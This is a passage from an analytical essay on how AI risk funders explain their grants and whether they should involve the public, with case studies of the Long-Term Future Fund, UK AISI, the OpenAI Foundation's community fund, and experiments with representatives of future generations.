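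Each grant's strongest supporter wrote up the reasons for it, so the reports presented the case for a grant better than they recorded disagreement about it. Readers could still contest the reasoning, and one of the fund's reports drew more than 100 comments, some critical of particular grants. In another discussion, a reader with experience in airborne disease said that people in effective altruism tended to seek advice from others who shared their values instead of from the leading experts. Other readers worried that criticism, especially personal criticism, would discourage future grantmakers from explaining their reasoning.

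The fund's explanations got shorter as its workload grew. In a round of 27 grants, managers could write fairly detailed reasons for each. By the time the fund was making about 200 grants a year, most got a single sentence. A manager later wrote that the fund should give more feedback if it ever had about three times the staff capacity, but that for now faster decisions, more reviewers per grant and several other tasks mattered more. Open Philanthropy had also cut back its explanations as its workload grew, and any funder that grows quickly will probably face the same pressure unless it sets aside staff time for explanations.

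The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, publishes more about its grantmaking procedure than about individual decisions. It runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff judged each on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then considered the full proposals, and 60 received funding.

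Outsiders know the criteria, the stages and the winners. They also know that staff rejected about seven-eighths of the applicants at the first stage, so a complaint about bias should start there. But UK AISI did not publish scores with its announcement or explain whether the programme's partners, which include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, had any say in the choice. That would be useful to know, because alignment research could embarrass these companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total. AISI is a public body, so ministers must at least answer to Parliament for it, while a private foundation has no equivalent.

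### The complaint about written criteria

Jason Green-Lowe has sharply criticized how AI risk funders explain their decisions. He led the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws and closed in 2025 after running out of money. He argues that the five largest AI safety funders of the time judged most AI governance applications informally, without scoring them against written criteria. He sent the funders a draft a week before publishing, and several corrected details, though he says none of the corrections undermined his main point.

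His evidence starts with what the funders told CAIP when they turned it down.

| Funder | Explanation to CAIP |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | CAIP's added impact fell short of its high bar for lobbying groups, and it had doubts about CAIP's political skill and record |
| Longview Philanthropy | CAIP was doing good work, but its donors had more promising options than they could fund |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A form letter, which blamed the lack of detail on the number of applications |
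| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Anonymous comments from its evaluators, and one round of follow-up questions |
| Macroscopic | It had discussed the application with advisers and decided against it |

Green-Lowe says donors eventually told CAIP that other groups were more cost-effective, but could not or would not explain what they were measuring. He says he would probably have accepted the decision if a funder had told him that CAIP had offended people or that its proposals were unrealistic. He also believes the funders gave too much weight to a colleague's loss of interest in the group. Because the funders did not publish their reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether he is right.

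He is not neutral, since these funders rejected his applications and he wants them to spend more on advocacy, his own field. A sympathetic account of CAIP's closure blamed its hiring mistakes as well as the funders. Two other applicants complained that Open Philanthropy gave them too little detail, but these are only a few disappointed people, and those who got grants may have had fuller conversations with staff.

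The claim that there were no written criteria is also too strong if taken literally. Open Philanthropy published six considerations for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, though it said it weighed them "holistically". At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, at one point 2.9. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists factors such as track record and "theory of change" (an account of how the work would make AI safer). The fund says it will still back a promising project whose theory is vague.

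These funders lacked a method for getting from the criteria to the decision. An applicant couldn't tell how much each factor counted, what earned a high mark, or which factor had led to a rejection. Green-Lowe compares this with his five years at HomeBase, which managed competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 American counties. Its rubrics gave, for instance, up to eight points for providing the promised number of apartments and up to three for enrolling residents in health insurance, and everyone could see the final scores.

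A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, which the homelessness programmes disprove. The manager's better argument was that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles, although each manager could write down their own. Another grantmaker worried that advocates would chase whatever the rubric counted, for example by booking hundreds of pointless meetings with junior congressional staff. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the quality of meetings, and could still override the total.

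Others doubted that numbers would mean much. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had once suggested comparing projects by "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later concluded that good cost-effectiveness estimates were too difficult, so grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best judgment. Green-Lowe had tried the method in a 15-page estimate of CAIP's work for a possible donor. Such an estimate depends on the chance that a law passes, the chance that it works and the size of the danger, and changing any of the three could give a very different answer.

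The last objection was about staffing. A commenter on Green-Lowe's argument who had experience hiring grantmakers said that few qualified people wanted the job full time. Assessing a part-timer's judgment takes about as long as assessing a full-timer's, though the part-timer does perhaps a quarter of the work. This helps explain why feedback is scarce, but funders need to write scoring criteria only once a round. Green-Lowe estimated that Open Philanthropy could design and explain proper rubrics for about $600,000 a year, roughly half a percent of its AI governance grants.

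Funders should write down how they weigh their criteria, but the case for copying HomeBase's point system is weaker. Counties run similar programmes every year and can count the apartments they provide, whereas few AI governance projects are alike and the outcome that matters may never be visible. Rubrics also have biases. In the blinded test of voting methods, small organisations did worse under a rubric. People would probably learn more from a paragraph on each criterion, with the applicant's main weakness stated plainly, than from a total out of 100.

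### What publication achieves without any power of sanction

Writing down reasons can improve decisions even if no outsider reads them. Staff who expect to publish must put vague impressions into words, and grantees can point out errors before publication. But a funder can get much of this benefit by writing carefully for colleagues, so the benefit alone is not a strong argument for publishing.

Publishing reasons is a stronger check on a funder that needs other people's money. Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund could read its reports and, if they disagreed, give elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's two main donors can already see its reasoning, so publishing it would not give anyone else the power to withhold its budget.

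Critics can still damage a funder's reputation. Karnofsky's worry about putting off staff and partners suggests that Open Philanthropy took this risk seriously, so published reasons give outsiders some leverage. People who write well and know the field can use that leverage much more easily than others. A funder can also respond by publishing less, as Open Philanthropy did.

Published reasons can help other funders too. Coefficient Giving might decline a project because it doubts the leader, because the work is outside its remit, or because its donors dislike the politics. Only doubts about the leader should make another funder cautious. If nobody knows which reason applied, a refusal by the largest funder can put off everyone else. A published refusal could therefore help applicants, but a harsh one would hurt them, so the funder should let them choose whether to make it public.

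### Cheaper ways to explain grants

A funder could publish its scoring criteria before each round, with the weight of each and an example of a strong answer. Applicants with no chance could decide not to apply, and critics could challenge the priorities without seeing confidential files. If staff departed from the criteria for a grant, they could write a short note explaining why. The risk that applicants will game the criteria grows with the size of the grant, so publishing them works best for rounds of many small grants.

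A funder could publish its reasons for sensitive grants after a delay. In 2016 Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy would generally hold back even the basic details of sensitive grants until it had settled on a good way to communicate about them. An open-ended delay can last forever. A better rule would have the funder set a publication date when it makes the grant, such as one year later, and give a written reason for any extension. Many AI risk funders expect dramatic changes within a few years, so an explanation published after five years might come too late to influence anything.

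Publishing reasons after a delay also lets outsiders check a funder's predictions. Longview says its recommendations to donors include quantitative predictions of what a grant will achieve. Suppose staff gave a 60% chance that a research group would hire five people and publish a test that an AI company adopted. A year later, the funder could publish the forecast next to the result. Over 50 grants, outsiders could see whether events staff called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. This would test the staff's judgment about grantees, but not their belief that the work makes a catastrophe less likely.

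Some files will always be too sensitive to publish. A funder could let a few outsiders read a random sample of these under a confidentiality agreement and publish their overall findings. If one file in ten contained a serious error, a sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one. If only one in fifty did, the chance would fall to about 33%, so the readers should also see every very large grant. The funder should not pick the files, and ideally someone else, such as an outside review panel, would pick the readers. The sample should include rejected applications, because readers who see only successful ones can't tell whether staff keep turning down the same kind of applicant.

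## Public input at AI funders so far

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and Manifund expects it to be the second-largest funder of AI risk work in 2026. In 2025, before the foundation made its first grants, OpenAI appointed a temporary commission to find out what community groups wanted it to do with its money. A fund for these groups followed and had awarded $100 million by October 2026. The commission's advice had little visible influence on the rest of the foundation's spending, including its work on severe risks.

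### The Nonprofit Commission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. It later moved most of its staff into a for-profit arm that the nonprofit's board still controlled. By April 2025 it wanted to become more fully for-profit, which required approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers*, an Associated Press report on AM 590 The Answer's site. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early investor, was also suing the company.

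That month OpenAI named four advisers to its new Nonprofit Commission: Dolores Huerta, a veteran labour and civil rights activist; Monica Lozano, a former media executive; Robert Ross, president of The California Endowment, a health foundation; and Jack Oliver, a political and financial adviser. Daniel Zingale, who had advised three California governors, led the work. The Decoder reported that the Commission would focus on California and had 90 days to produce a preliminary report.

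OpenAI chose the advisers on its Nonprofit Commission, who then decided whom to consult. Over three months they heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations, through seven community listening sessions, formal requests for input, and conversations with colleagues and acquaintances. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) says the organisations represent over seven million Americans. That number measures the organisations' reach, and most of those people had presumably never heard of the Commission.

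Its list of participants has about 150 entries, a few of them repeated. Most are Californian unions, food banks, colleges, clinics, youth groups and community foundations. It also includes the Dolores Huerta Foundation and The California Endowment, so two of the advisers had existing ties to organisations they heard from. Only a handful work on risks from advanced AI, among them the Alignment Research Center and the AI Futures Project.

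Unlike the organisers of a citizens' assembly, the Commission did not draw participants by lot, and its report describes no vote on priorities. Participants offered ideas, and the four advisers and Zingale decided which of them became recommendations. The Commission admitted in its report that some communities doubted the process itself, because they had seen researchers take their knowledge and institutions include them only for show. Participants also complained that consultation often comes after the important decisions have been made.

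### What the Commission recommended

The Commission published ten recommendations in July 2025. Three were about how the nonprofit should govern itself, and included a binding charter of values, a board loyal to the public mission above all, guaranteed money from the company, and a fair valuation of any assets transferred to the nonprofit or governed by it. Others were about what to fund, such as local organising, worker power, AI education and an emergency fund for civic groups. The rest were mostly about how to give. The Commission wanted long-term grants, term limits for grantmaking staff, and formal ways for communities to object and to see how their advice had changed decisions.

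Safety research is not among the ten recommendations. Earlier in the report, the Commission listed it seventh of ten funding priorities, asking for independent safety research and suggesting that unions, ethicists and human rights groups help test AI systems for dangers. The fourth recommendation lists the main funding priorities again but leaves out safety. The Commission worried more about AI deepening inequality, mistrust and social division than about people losing control of it.

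OpenAI's instructions probably contributed to this. It had asked how its nonprofit could help communities and charities that work on problems such as health, education and public service. A commission that spent three months asking food banks and youth groups about that would naturally produce ideas for helping them. Its report is weak evidence of how the same people would have ranked community grants against work on catastrophic risk, because nobody asked them to choose.

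### From the report to a fund

The recommendations were not binding, as Newsday noted. In its response, OpenAI's board thanked the Commission and called the contributions valuable, but did not commit to any particular recommendation.

One day after the Commission's report came out, OpenAI announced an initial $50 million for nonprofit and community organisations. *A $50 million fund to build with communities* presents the money as an answer to the Commission's call for immediate help to front-line groups. OpenAI presumably chose the amount before the report was published.

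OpenAI's fund differed from the one the Commission had described. The Commission wanted a fast-moving emergency fund, designed with help from community partners and meant mainly to sustain groups whose funders had withdrawn. OpenAI held an open call for work on AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity, and announced the first awards four and a half months after promising the money. Its July announcement had said the fund might support community organising, one of the Commission's main interests, but neither the call nor OpenAI's August notice, *Supporting nonprofit and community innovation* (2025), mentioned organising.

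The Commission wanted funders to trust their grantees, and OpenAI did so by making the grants unrestricted. The Commission had also urged the nonprofit to work through community foundations and other local institutions. The 2025 rules excluded anyone who would pass the money on, but in 2026 the foundation admitted some of these organisations, under stricter terms than other grantees.

### Who chose the grantees

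OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) sets out the rules of the first call, which ran from 8 September to 8 October. Applicants had to be American charities with annual budgets below $10 million, but did not need experience with AI. OpenAI said it would mainly consider charities with budgets above $500,000. This lower limit excluded many of the small grassroots groups the Commission wanted to reach.

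Nearly 3,000 organisations applied to OpenAI's People-First AI Fund. Granted AI, which sells software to grant applicants, reports in its guide *OpenAI's $50M People-First AI Fund* that a person read every application. Outside grantmaking experts, independent advisers and members of the Nonprofit Commission took part in the review. Digital Watch Observatory's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits* describes several stages of human review. The foundation's board then made the final decisions, according to another Associated Press report, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). This counts as consultation on the scale of participation, as does the advice nine organisations gave the Survival and Flourishing Fund on disputed grants.

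About 7% of applicants succeeded, and the 208 winners shared $40.5 million, an average of about $195,000. They included journalism organisations, dance companies and community groups, and few specialised in technology. A youth orchestra organisation in Pittsburgh received $90,000, about a tenth of its annual budget. It planned to look into an app that would record rehearsals and match the conductor's comments to the right passages.

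The board chose the recipients of the remaining $9.5 million itself. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) names six recipients, five in health and one in journalism. They would average almost $1.6 million each, about eight times as much as the winners of the open call. One was a research centre at Boston Children's Hospital, although the open call had excluded centres inside larger institutions. The foundation said that health and local news had emerged as strong themes in the first round. The board was therefore responding, at least loosely, to what the community groups had told it, though it picked a different kind of organisation.

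The OpenAI Foundation promised another $50 million for 2026. Its *Committing to communities* (2026) opened the second call with new focus areas: community support services, arts and culture, and local journalism. The foundation expected to favour groups with budgets of $1 million to $8 million. The main text of the call lists what strong applicants should show, such as close ties to the people they serve, but does not name the judges.

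On 1 October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced 163 recipients in 35 states and Washington, D.C., with an average grant of about $307,000. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes JustFix, a New York recipient that is exploring AI tools to help renters understand rent records and deal with eviction. Renters and organisers are helping to shape that work. Another recipient, the Nashville Jazz Workshop, wants to make its concert archive searchable.

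The foundation said it had based the new focus areas partly on "feedback from communities", but did not say in its announcements which feedback had led to which change. The Commission had asked for that explanation so that people could see how their advice had shaped a decision or learn why it had not.

### How much of the money outsiders influenced

The People-First AI Fund is small compared with the OpenAI Foundation's other plans. Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. The foundation has also committed $25 billion over a longer period to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the dangers of AI.

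| Commitment | Amount | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, first open call | $40.5 million | The Commission asked for a fund; outside reviewers advised the board |
| People-First AI Fund, board's own grants | $9.5 million | The board cited themes from the open call |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | The foundation cited community feedback on the focus areas |
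| Economic futures, initial sum | $250 million | Unions, small business owners, economists and others gave their views |
| AI resilience, first grants | More than $130 million | None described when the foundation set out the programme |
| All programmes, over about a year | At least $1 billion | Varies by programme |
| Curing diseases and AI resilience, long term | $25 billion | Varies by programme |

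The fund's 2026 round is 5% of the $1 billion, which also covers other programmes in the table. The whole $100 million is 0.4% of the $25 billion. This comparison only indicates scale, because community grants were never supposed to come out of the $25 billion. Still, the Commission's three main themes were economic opportunity, AI literacy and a more democratic kind of philanthropy, and did not include disease or AI resilience.

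The Commission may have had some influence outside the fund. Its first theme was economic opportunity, and the foundation later committed $250 million to that subject, which Siddarth and Zaremba (2026) announced in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. Taylor says the foundation had begun talking with unions, small business owners, economists and civil society groups about jobs. Many governments and companies also worried about AI and employment, so the foundation might have started such a programme without the Commission. In August 2026 it set up another programme to help charities around the world use AI. OpenAI Foundation's *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* refers to experience with the People-First AI Fund.

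Taylor does not mention a values charter, regional decision-making or term limits for staff in his update. The Commission had also wanted the nonprofit to hire people from communities that technology had harmed or passed over, but the five senior staff in the update came mainly from OpenAI, other technology companies and Coefficient Giving. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He brings expertise on severe risks, which the board needs, but he does not represent the affected public.

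### AI resilience

The foundation's work on catastrophic risk falls under AI resilience, which OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba lists four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, keeping AI models under human control, and studying how AI affects young people. He says the foundation chose them because they combine large, near-term risks with the chance of immediate impact. He does not credit the Commission or describe any public consultation. Taylor's account of the programme does not mention consultation either, although he describes consultation on jobs a few lines earlier.

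Two parts of the programme resemble the Commission's suggestions, but both could have other origins. The Commission had asked for independent safety research, and Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate AI models, but AI safety researchers had called for independent testing for years. The Commission had also suggested research on young people's mental health and isolation, but OpenAI had its own reasons to care about this because it faced lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide. On this evidence, community groups influenced the grants to community groups, but there is no sign that they influenced the choice of severe risks or the amounts.

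The foundation could defend this division by saying that food bank staff know more than Zaremba about what a food bank needs and less about how to detect a new pathogen. But Zaremba's list also depends on judgments that don't require technical knowledge, such as how much of the money should go to young people's wellbeing and how much to preventing a pandemic. The foundation could have asked the same people these questions.

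### Whether the consultation was cover

People were suspicious from the start because OpenAI appointed its advisers while it was seeking approval for a restructuring that would decide what became of the nonprofit's assets. The Decoder's headline presented the new board as an attempt to fix OpenAI's image. If OpenAI wanted to show the attorneys general that its nonprofit had a serious purpose, appointing a commission that included a famous labour organiser was an easy way to do so.

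The Commission insisted on its independence. It said it had initiated every engagement on its own terms, and that OpenAI had given it unrestricted access to senior researchers. It treated the communities' scepticism as a useful form of accountability. Its advice also went further than a company looking for cover would probably want, recommending that the attorneys general keep overseeing the nonprofit and that the nonprofit remain protected from interference by the for-profit company. Zingale told reporters that AI was too important to leave to the private sector or to government alone.

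In October 2025 OpenAI reached an agreement with regulators and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit's board remained the highest authority, as the Commission had advised. The attorneys general probably deserve most of the credit for this, because they could block the restructuring and the Commission could not.

Critics still doubt that the board is independent enough. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring, welcomed trial testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally asked for model releases to be delayed. It also saw warning signs that the nonprofit was not overseeing the company as the agreements intended. A consultation about grants could not have settled its concern, which is oversight of OpenAI's models.

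People in effective altruism had a different complaint about the OpenAI Foundation's first list of grantees. Larks (2025) wrote in *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants* that the foundation seemed to have spread money across as many politicians' constituencies as possible. One commenter called the list the most "PR-optimized" he had ever seen, but added that many of the charities do some good. Another thought the grants belonged in OpenAI's marketing budget, and a third argued that global health charities would do 10 to 1,000 times as much good.

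The geographical spread is weak evidence of a political motive. The Commission had asked the nonprofit to fund rural, inland and tribal areas that technology and philanthropy usually neglect, so an honest attempt to follow its advice would also have reached many constituencies. The critics' objection about how much good the money did is stronger, but it applies to the Commission's priorities as much as to OpenAI's motives. The critics wanted the money to go where it would help most, whereas the Commission wanted American communities to have more say over it.

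The foundation also has a financial interest in the subject of its community grants, because it holds a large stake in OpenAI, which gains if more charities use AI. Grantees can choose any company's products or none, and the foundation says their choice does not affect its decisions. This protects them from pressure to buy from OpenAI. But both calls invited charities to explore what AI could do for them, and little in the 2026 focus areas would have suited a group that wanted to campaign against the use of AI.

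## Who is affected by a catastrophic AI risk

Most of the organisations that OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission heard from were Californian. That suited a fund for local charities, but an AI catastrophe could kill people anywhere, so it is hard to say which community a funder should ask about it. Participatory grantmaking rests on the claims that affected people have a right to a say and that they know things funders do not. These claims are easy to accept when disabled activists choose disability grants, but harder to apply to a risk that would affect everyone and has never happened.

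### The right to a say

The first claim rests on what political philosophers call the all-affected principle. In the version that Fung and Gray (2024) discuss in *The All-Affected Principle*, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The principle goes back to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "what touches all must be approved by all", which originally applied to several guardians in charge of one ward. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl offered it as a test of who should take part in government, though he noticed that it had odd implications. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

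*Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Goodin, argues that a democracy can't settle by vote who its voters are, since someone would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. It seems natural to include everyone a decision affects, but whom it affects depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who the voters are. Avoiding this circularity requires including everyone whom any possible choice might affect, which gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Goodin accepted that nobody could run such an electorate.

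Critics see this as a reason to drop the principle. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, replies that only essential interests should count, meaning people's interests in developing and governing their own lives. A woman's choice of husband may disappoint her other suitors, but that doesn't entitle them to a vote. Warren's limit shrinks the electorate for most decisions, but not for those about catastrophic AI risk, because dying, or living under AI systems that no human can control, would damage anyone's essential interests.

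A second way to limit the principle is to set how likely an effect must be before it counts. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, point out that any full version must specify whether it covers people who are actually, probably or only possibly affected. If only actual effects count, nobody has a claim to a say until the catastrophe arrives, when it would be too late to help. It seems better to treat exposure to a risk as an effect, as Fung and Gray report that the political theorist Melissa Lane does for climate change. On that view, a person in Lagos has a claim now, even if the catastrophe never happens.

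The principle also gives neighbours no special standing. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin argues that living close together was only a rough sign of what matters morally, which is how often, deeply, widely and certainly people's actions affect one another. Distance still matters for a laboratory that handles viruses, since an accident would reach the neighbours first. But if an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, living next door to its developer would make little difference to a person's risk. A panel of Americans, however carefully chosen, would leave out about 96% of the people at risk.

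Including everyone in funding decisions leaves each person with almost no influence. If every person alive had an equal share of the $1.85 billion that AI risk funders expect to spend in 2026, each would control about 23 cents. But voting is only one form of influence. Fung and Gray also mention speaking in a public forum and rules that make decision-makers review how their choices affect others. A funder can't hold a global vote on its grants, but it could meet weaker demands like these.

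### What a private donor owes

The principle was meant for governments, but Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue in *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle* that it also applies to private donors. They reason that in a just world, people would already have had an equal say in the laws that regulate donors, so donors could fairly use their own judgment within those laws. No institutions give people that say for the world as a whole, so part of the duty to include them falls on donors.

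Saunders-Hastings and Reich's other reason is that philanthropists, unlike most companies, justify what they do by the interests of the people they affect. From 2000 the Gates Foundation supported a large HIV programme in Botswana. By 2005 deaths from AIDS had fallen significantly, but maternal and child deaths had risen, and critics suspected that higher salaries in the HIV programme had drawn doctors away from primary care. Saunders-Hastings and Reich think that excluding people would be disrespectful even if a programme only benefited them, because it treats them as unable to judge their own interests.

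This second argument fits AI risk less well. A donor who believes that AI could kill everyone is trying to save himself too, so accusing him of paternalism is harder. Jennifer Rubenstein's *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations* (2024) examines a stricter form of the principle, in which only affected people should have a say. That form could justify taking decisions about disability grants away from donors who aren't disabled. It can't exclude anyone from decisions about AI risk, but it gives the donor no stronger claim to a say than anyone else.

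Saunders-Hastings and Reich also accept that donors may have wide discretion over whether and where to give. Their argument is mainly about how donors give, so it offers little support for a public vote on whether a foundation should fund AI risk work at all. It is more useful to people who, once a foundation has chosen that cause, want a say over grants that impose risks of their own, such as the virus experiment, or over how the foundation tries to protect them.

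### People not yet born

If humans permanently lost control to AI, everyone born afterwards would live with the result, so the principle seems to include them. Extinction is a harder case because the people who would have been born never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be wronged by not being created. It also worsens Goodin's circularity problem, because the decision helps determine who will ever be alive to have a claim.

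*Defining the demos* (2012) rejects the idea that being affected by a decision entitles someone to a vote on it. It argues that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, and not everyone with interests is an agent. This would rule out votes for the unborn. The paper asks what any group may do to those outside it, rather than who should decide. A funder who took this view would protect future people with fixed limits on its grants, such as a ban on paying for work that makes pathogens more dangerous, and would not reserve a seat for them.

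### What affected people know

The second claim for participation is about knowledge, and "affected people" could bring at least three sorts.

| Knowledge | Who has it | What it could help a funder judge | Can a panel supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct experience of present AI harms | For example, people whom faulty software has refused a benefit, or targets of faked images | Which harms go unnoticed, and how companies treat complaints | Yes, if the funder recruits such people deliberately |
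| Specialist knowledge of a possible catastrophe | Researchers in AI, biology and computer security | Whether a project could work and which dangers it addresses | Only with the help of expert advisers |
| Knowledge of one's own values | Everyone | What is worth protecting, and at what cost | Yes, and a broad sample can show how much people differ |

The Camden residents who warned that a uniformed partner would frighten young people away had relevant experience, but nobody has comparable experience of an AI catastrophe. People harmed by existing AI systems do have related knowledge. Someone who spent a year trying to make a company admit its software had made a mistake has good reason to doubt that companies will promptly report dangerous failures. This is useful to a funder choosing between voluntary and legal standards, though it won't help anyone judge whether a model can design a virus.

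No one has seen an AI catastrophe, so specialists extrapolate from experiments, smaller accidents and theory, and they disagree widely. They can still tell a sound experiment from a bad one, which most residents could not do without a lot of help. The uncertainty is a reason to hear several experts who disagree, but it doesn't make a lay person's guess about the probability as good as theirs.

The claim is strongest on questions of value, where grantmakers have no special authority. These include how much a society should give up, for example in medical progress, to remove a small chance of disaster, how much surveillance of laboratories and computers is acceptable, and whether a future in which people are comfortable but no longer in charge is nearly as bad as extinction. Many people will never have considered these questions, so panel members would need time to work out what they think.

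### An assembly drawn from the whole world

In 2021, civil society groups tried to consult the whole world by lottery. Their Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis brought together 100 people online. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* explains that the organisers drew 100 points on the globe by lottery, using a NASA database of population density, and recruited a community organisation as near as possible to each point to look for local candidates. According to a description carried by UNA-UK, the United Nations Association in Britain, about 60% of the members came from Asia and 17% from Africa, half were women, 70% earned $10 a day or less, and almost a third did not think climate change was a crisis.

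The Global Assembly's 100 members spent 68 hours together between 7 October and 18 December. According to its facilitation guide, more than 50 people supported them, and all but two members stayed to the end. But 100 people are very few for a global assembly. Each represented almost 80 million others, and a country of 30 million had slightly less than a one-in-three chance of having a member.

In *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the assembly through 48 interviews, surveys and observation of the discussions. They focused their interviews on disadvantaged members, so they probably heard more about difficulties than they would have from a random sample. Some members had poor internet connections or power cuts. English was the common language, and uneven translation may have kept people from expressing themselves fully. Paid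 work and family duties left some members with little time.

The members were diverse, but their discussions were less so. Few people challenged an economy based on growth or questioned the reality of climate change. The evaluators think the experts may have limited the debate. Members treated facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates. They also had little chance to question the expert speakers, because many of the talks were prerecorded. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process* reports that an expert committee, not the members, chose the question. The assembly presented its proposals at the COP26 climate conference that November, but found it hard to influence the negotiations.

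A world assembly on AI risk would face the same obstacles, and its members would have no experience of an AI catastrophe to draw on. That would be a disadvantage, because members of the climate assembly were most engaged when they made videos or songs about their own experience of climate change.

### Stand-ins for future people

A lottery can select anyone alive, but people not yet born need someone to speak for them. A few governments have appointed an official to do this. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies and recommend changes but cannot veto their decisions. Israel's parliament set up a similar commission in 2001 and let it lapse after one term. United Nations University's *Future Design* reported that the UN was appointing a Special Envoy on Future Generations, as its member states had promised in the 2024 Pact for the Future.

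The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo gives ordinary participants the role of representing future generations. In *Future Design* (2019), he recalls proposing a "Ministry of the Future", in which some living people would negotiate with the rest on behalf of a later generation. He then learned that the Iroquois had long considered decisions affecting later generations from the standpoint of the seventh generation to come. The Japanese town of Yahaba was the first to put his idea into practice.

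*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* summarises the first experiment on the method, which took place at Kochi University of Technology in 2014. The researchers put students into groups of three, and five groups formed a chain of "generations". Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and decide how to share the one it chose. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If a group took the larger sum, both options fell by 900 yen for the next group, and if it took the smaller sum, they stayed the same.

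In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group had to argue on behalf of later groups. This person was paid from the same pot as the other two, so the role brought no extra money.

| | Groups without a stand-in | Groups with a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose the sustainable option | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Ordinary members who favoured it at the end | 21 of 75 (28%) | 36 of 67 (54%) |
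| Stand-ins who favoured it at the end | – | 23 of 33 (70%) |

In the second row, only one of the three group members was a stand-in, but the other members also moved towards the sustainable option. The effect appeared mainly in groups where at least one member had scored as less generous on a separate questionnaire. When all three members had scored as generous, about half the groups chose the sustainable option with or without a stand-in.

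The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Each group saw the choices of earlier groups in its chain, which could influence its own, and there were only twelve chains. The researchers also warned that Japanese students taking instructions from professors might feel obliged to play the part well. The "future generation" was in a waiting room, and no one could lose more than a few hundred yen.

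In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) tested a version without a separate stand-in. Each person first imagined being in the next generation and said what they would want the present generation to do, then made the real choice. This also made people choose more sustainably, particularly when the future was in most danger. A funder could try it with its own staff at almost no cost.

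### Whether a stand-in answers to anyone

*The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* notes that future people cannot take part in today's decisions or hold anyone to account afterwards. Someone who speaks for them can therefore attribute any opinion to them without being contradicted. This matters for AI risk funders because some already defend their choices by pointing to the huge number of people who might live in the future. If such a funder chooses who speaks for future people, it will probably hear its own views repeated.

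In the Kochi experiment, the next group clearly wanted more money. It is much less clear what future people would want from AI policy. Delaying AI might save them from a catastrophe, or it might postpone cures and wealth they would have enjoyed, so two people sincerely trying to represent them could disagree completely.

Defenders can reply that living people can hold the stand-in to account on behalf of those who can't. Courts already do this for children too young to understand the process. They appoint a guardian, hear complaints and can replace a guardian who neglects the child's interests. For a funder, an outside body would choose the stand-in for a fixed term, and the stand-in would publish the arguments made in the role. The Welsh commissioner works partly in this way, since public bodies must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations.

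Another part of the reply is that leaving the seat empty doesn't make the decision any more accountable to future people. In the experiment, groups without a stand-in chose for the next generation anyway, and usually took the larger sum. Some interests are also safe to assume, such as being alive and having some control over one's own society.

I find the reply a convincing defence of having someone argue the case, but a less convincing one of giving that person many votes. Saunders-Hastings and Reich distinguish between considering people's interests and giving people power over decisions. Only the first is possible for people not yet born, and a stand-in with a large block of votes would be a living person with extra power. A funder could reduce the danger of hearing only its own views by appointing two stand-ins, one to argue that future people would want more caution and the other that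 they would want the benefits of AI sooner.

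## Whether public input would move money away from catastrophic risks

AI risk funders pay for work that most other donors ignore. If they shared their decisions with the public, the public might prefer to spend the money on something else. This prediction, the dilution argument, has four steps:

1. Funders of catastrophic risk work look for neglected causes, and these are causes that most people do not rank high.
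2. People who join a panel or an assembly bring those rankings with them.
3. Hearing evidence and discussing it does not change the rankings enough.
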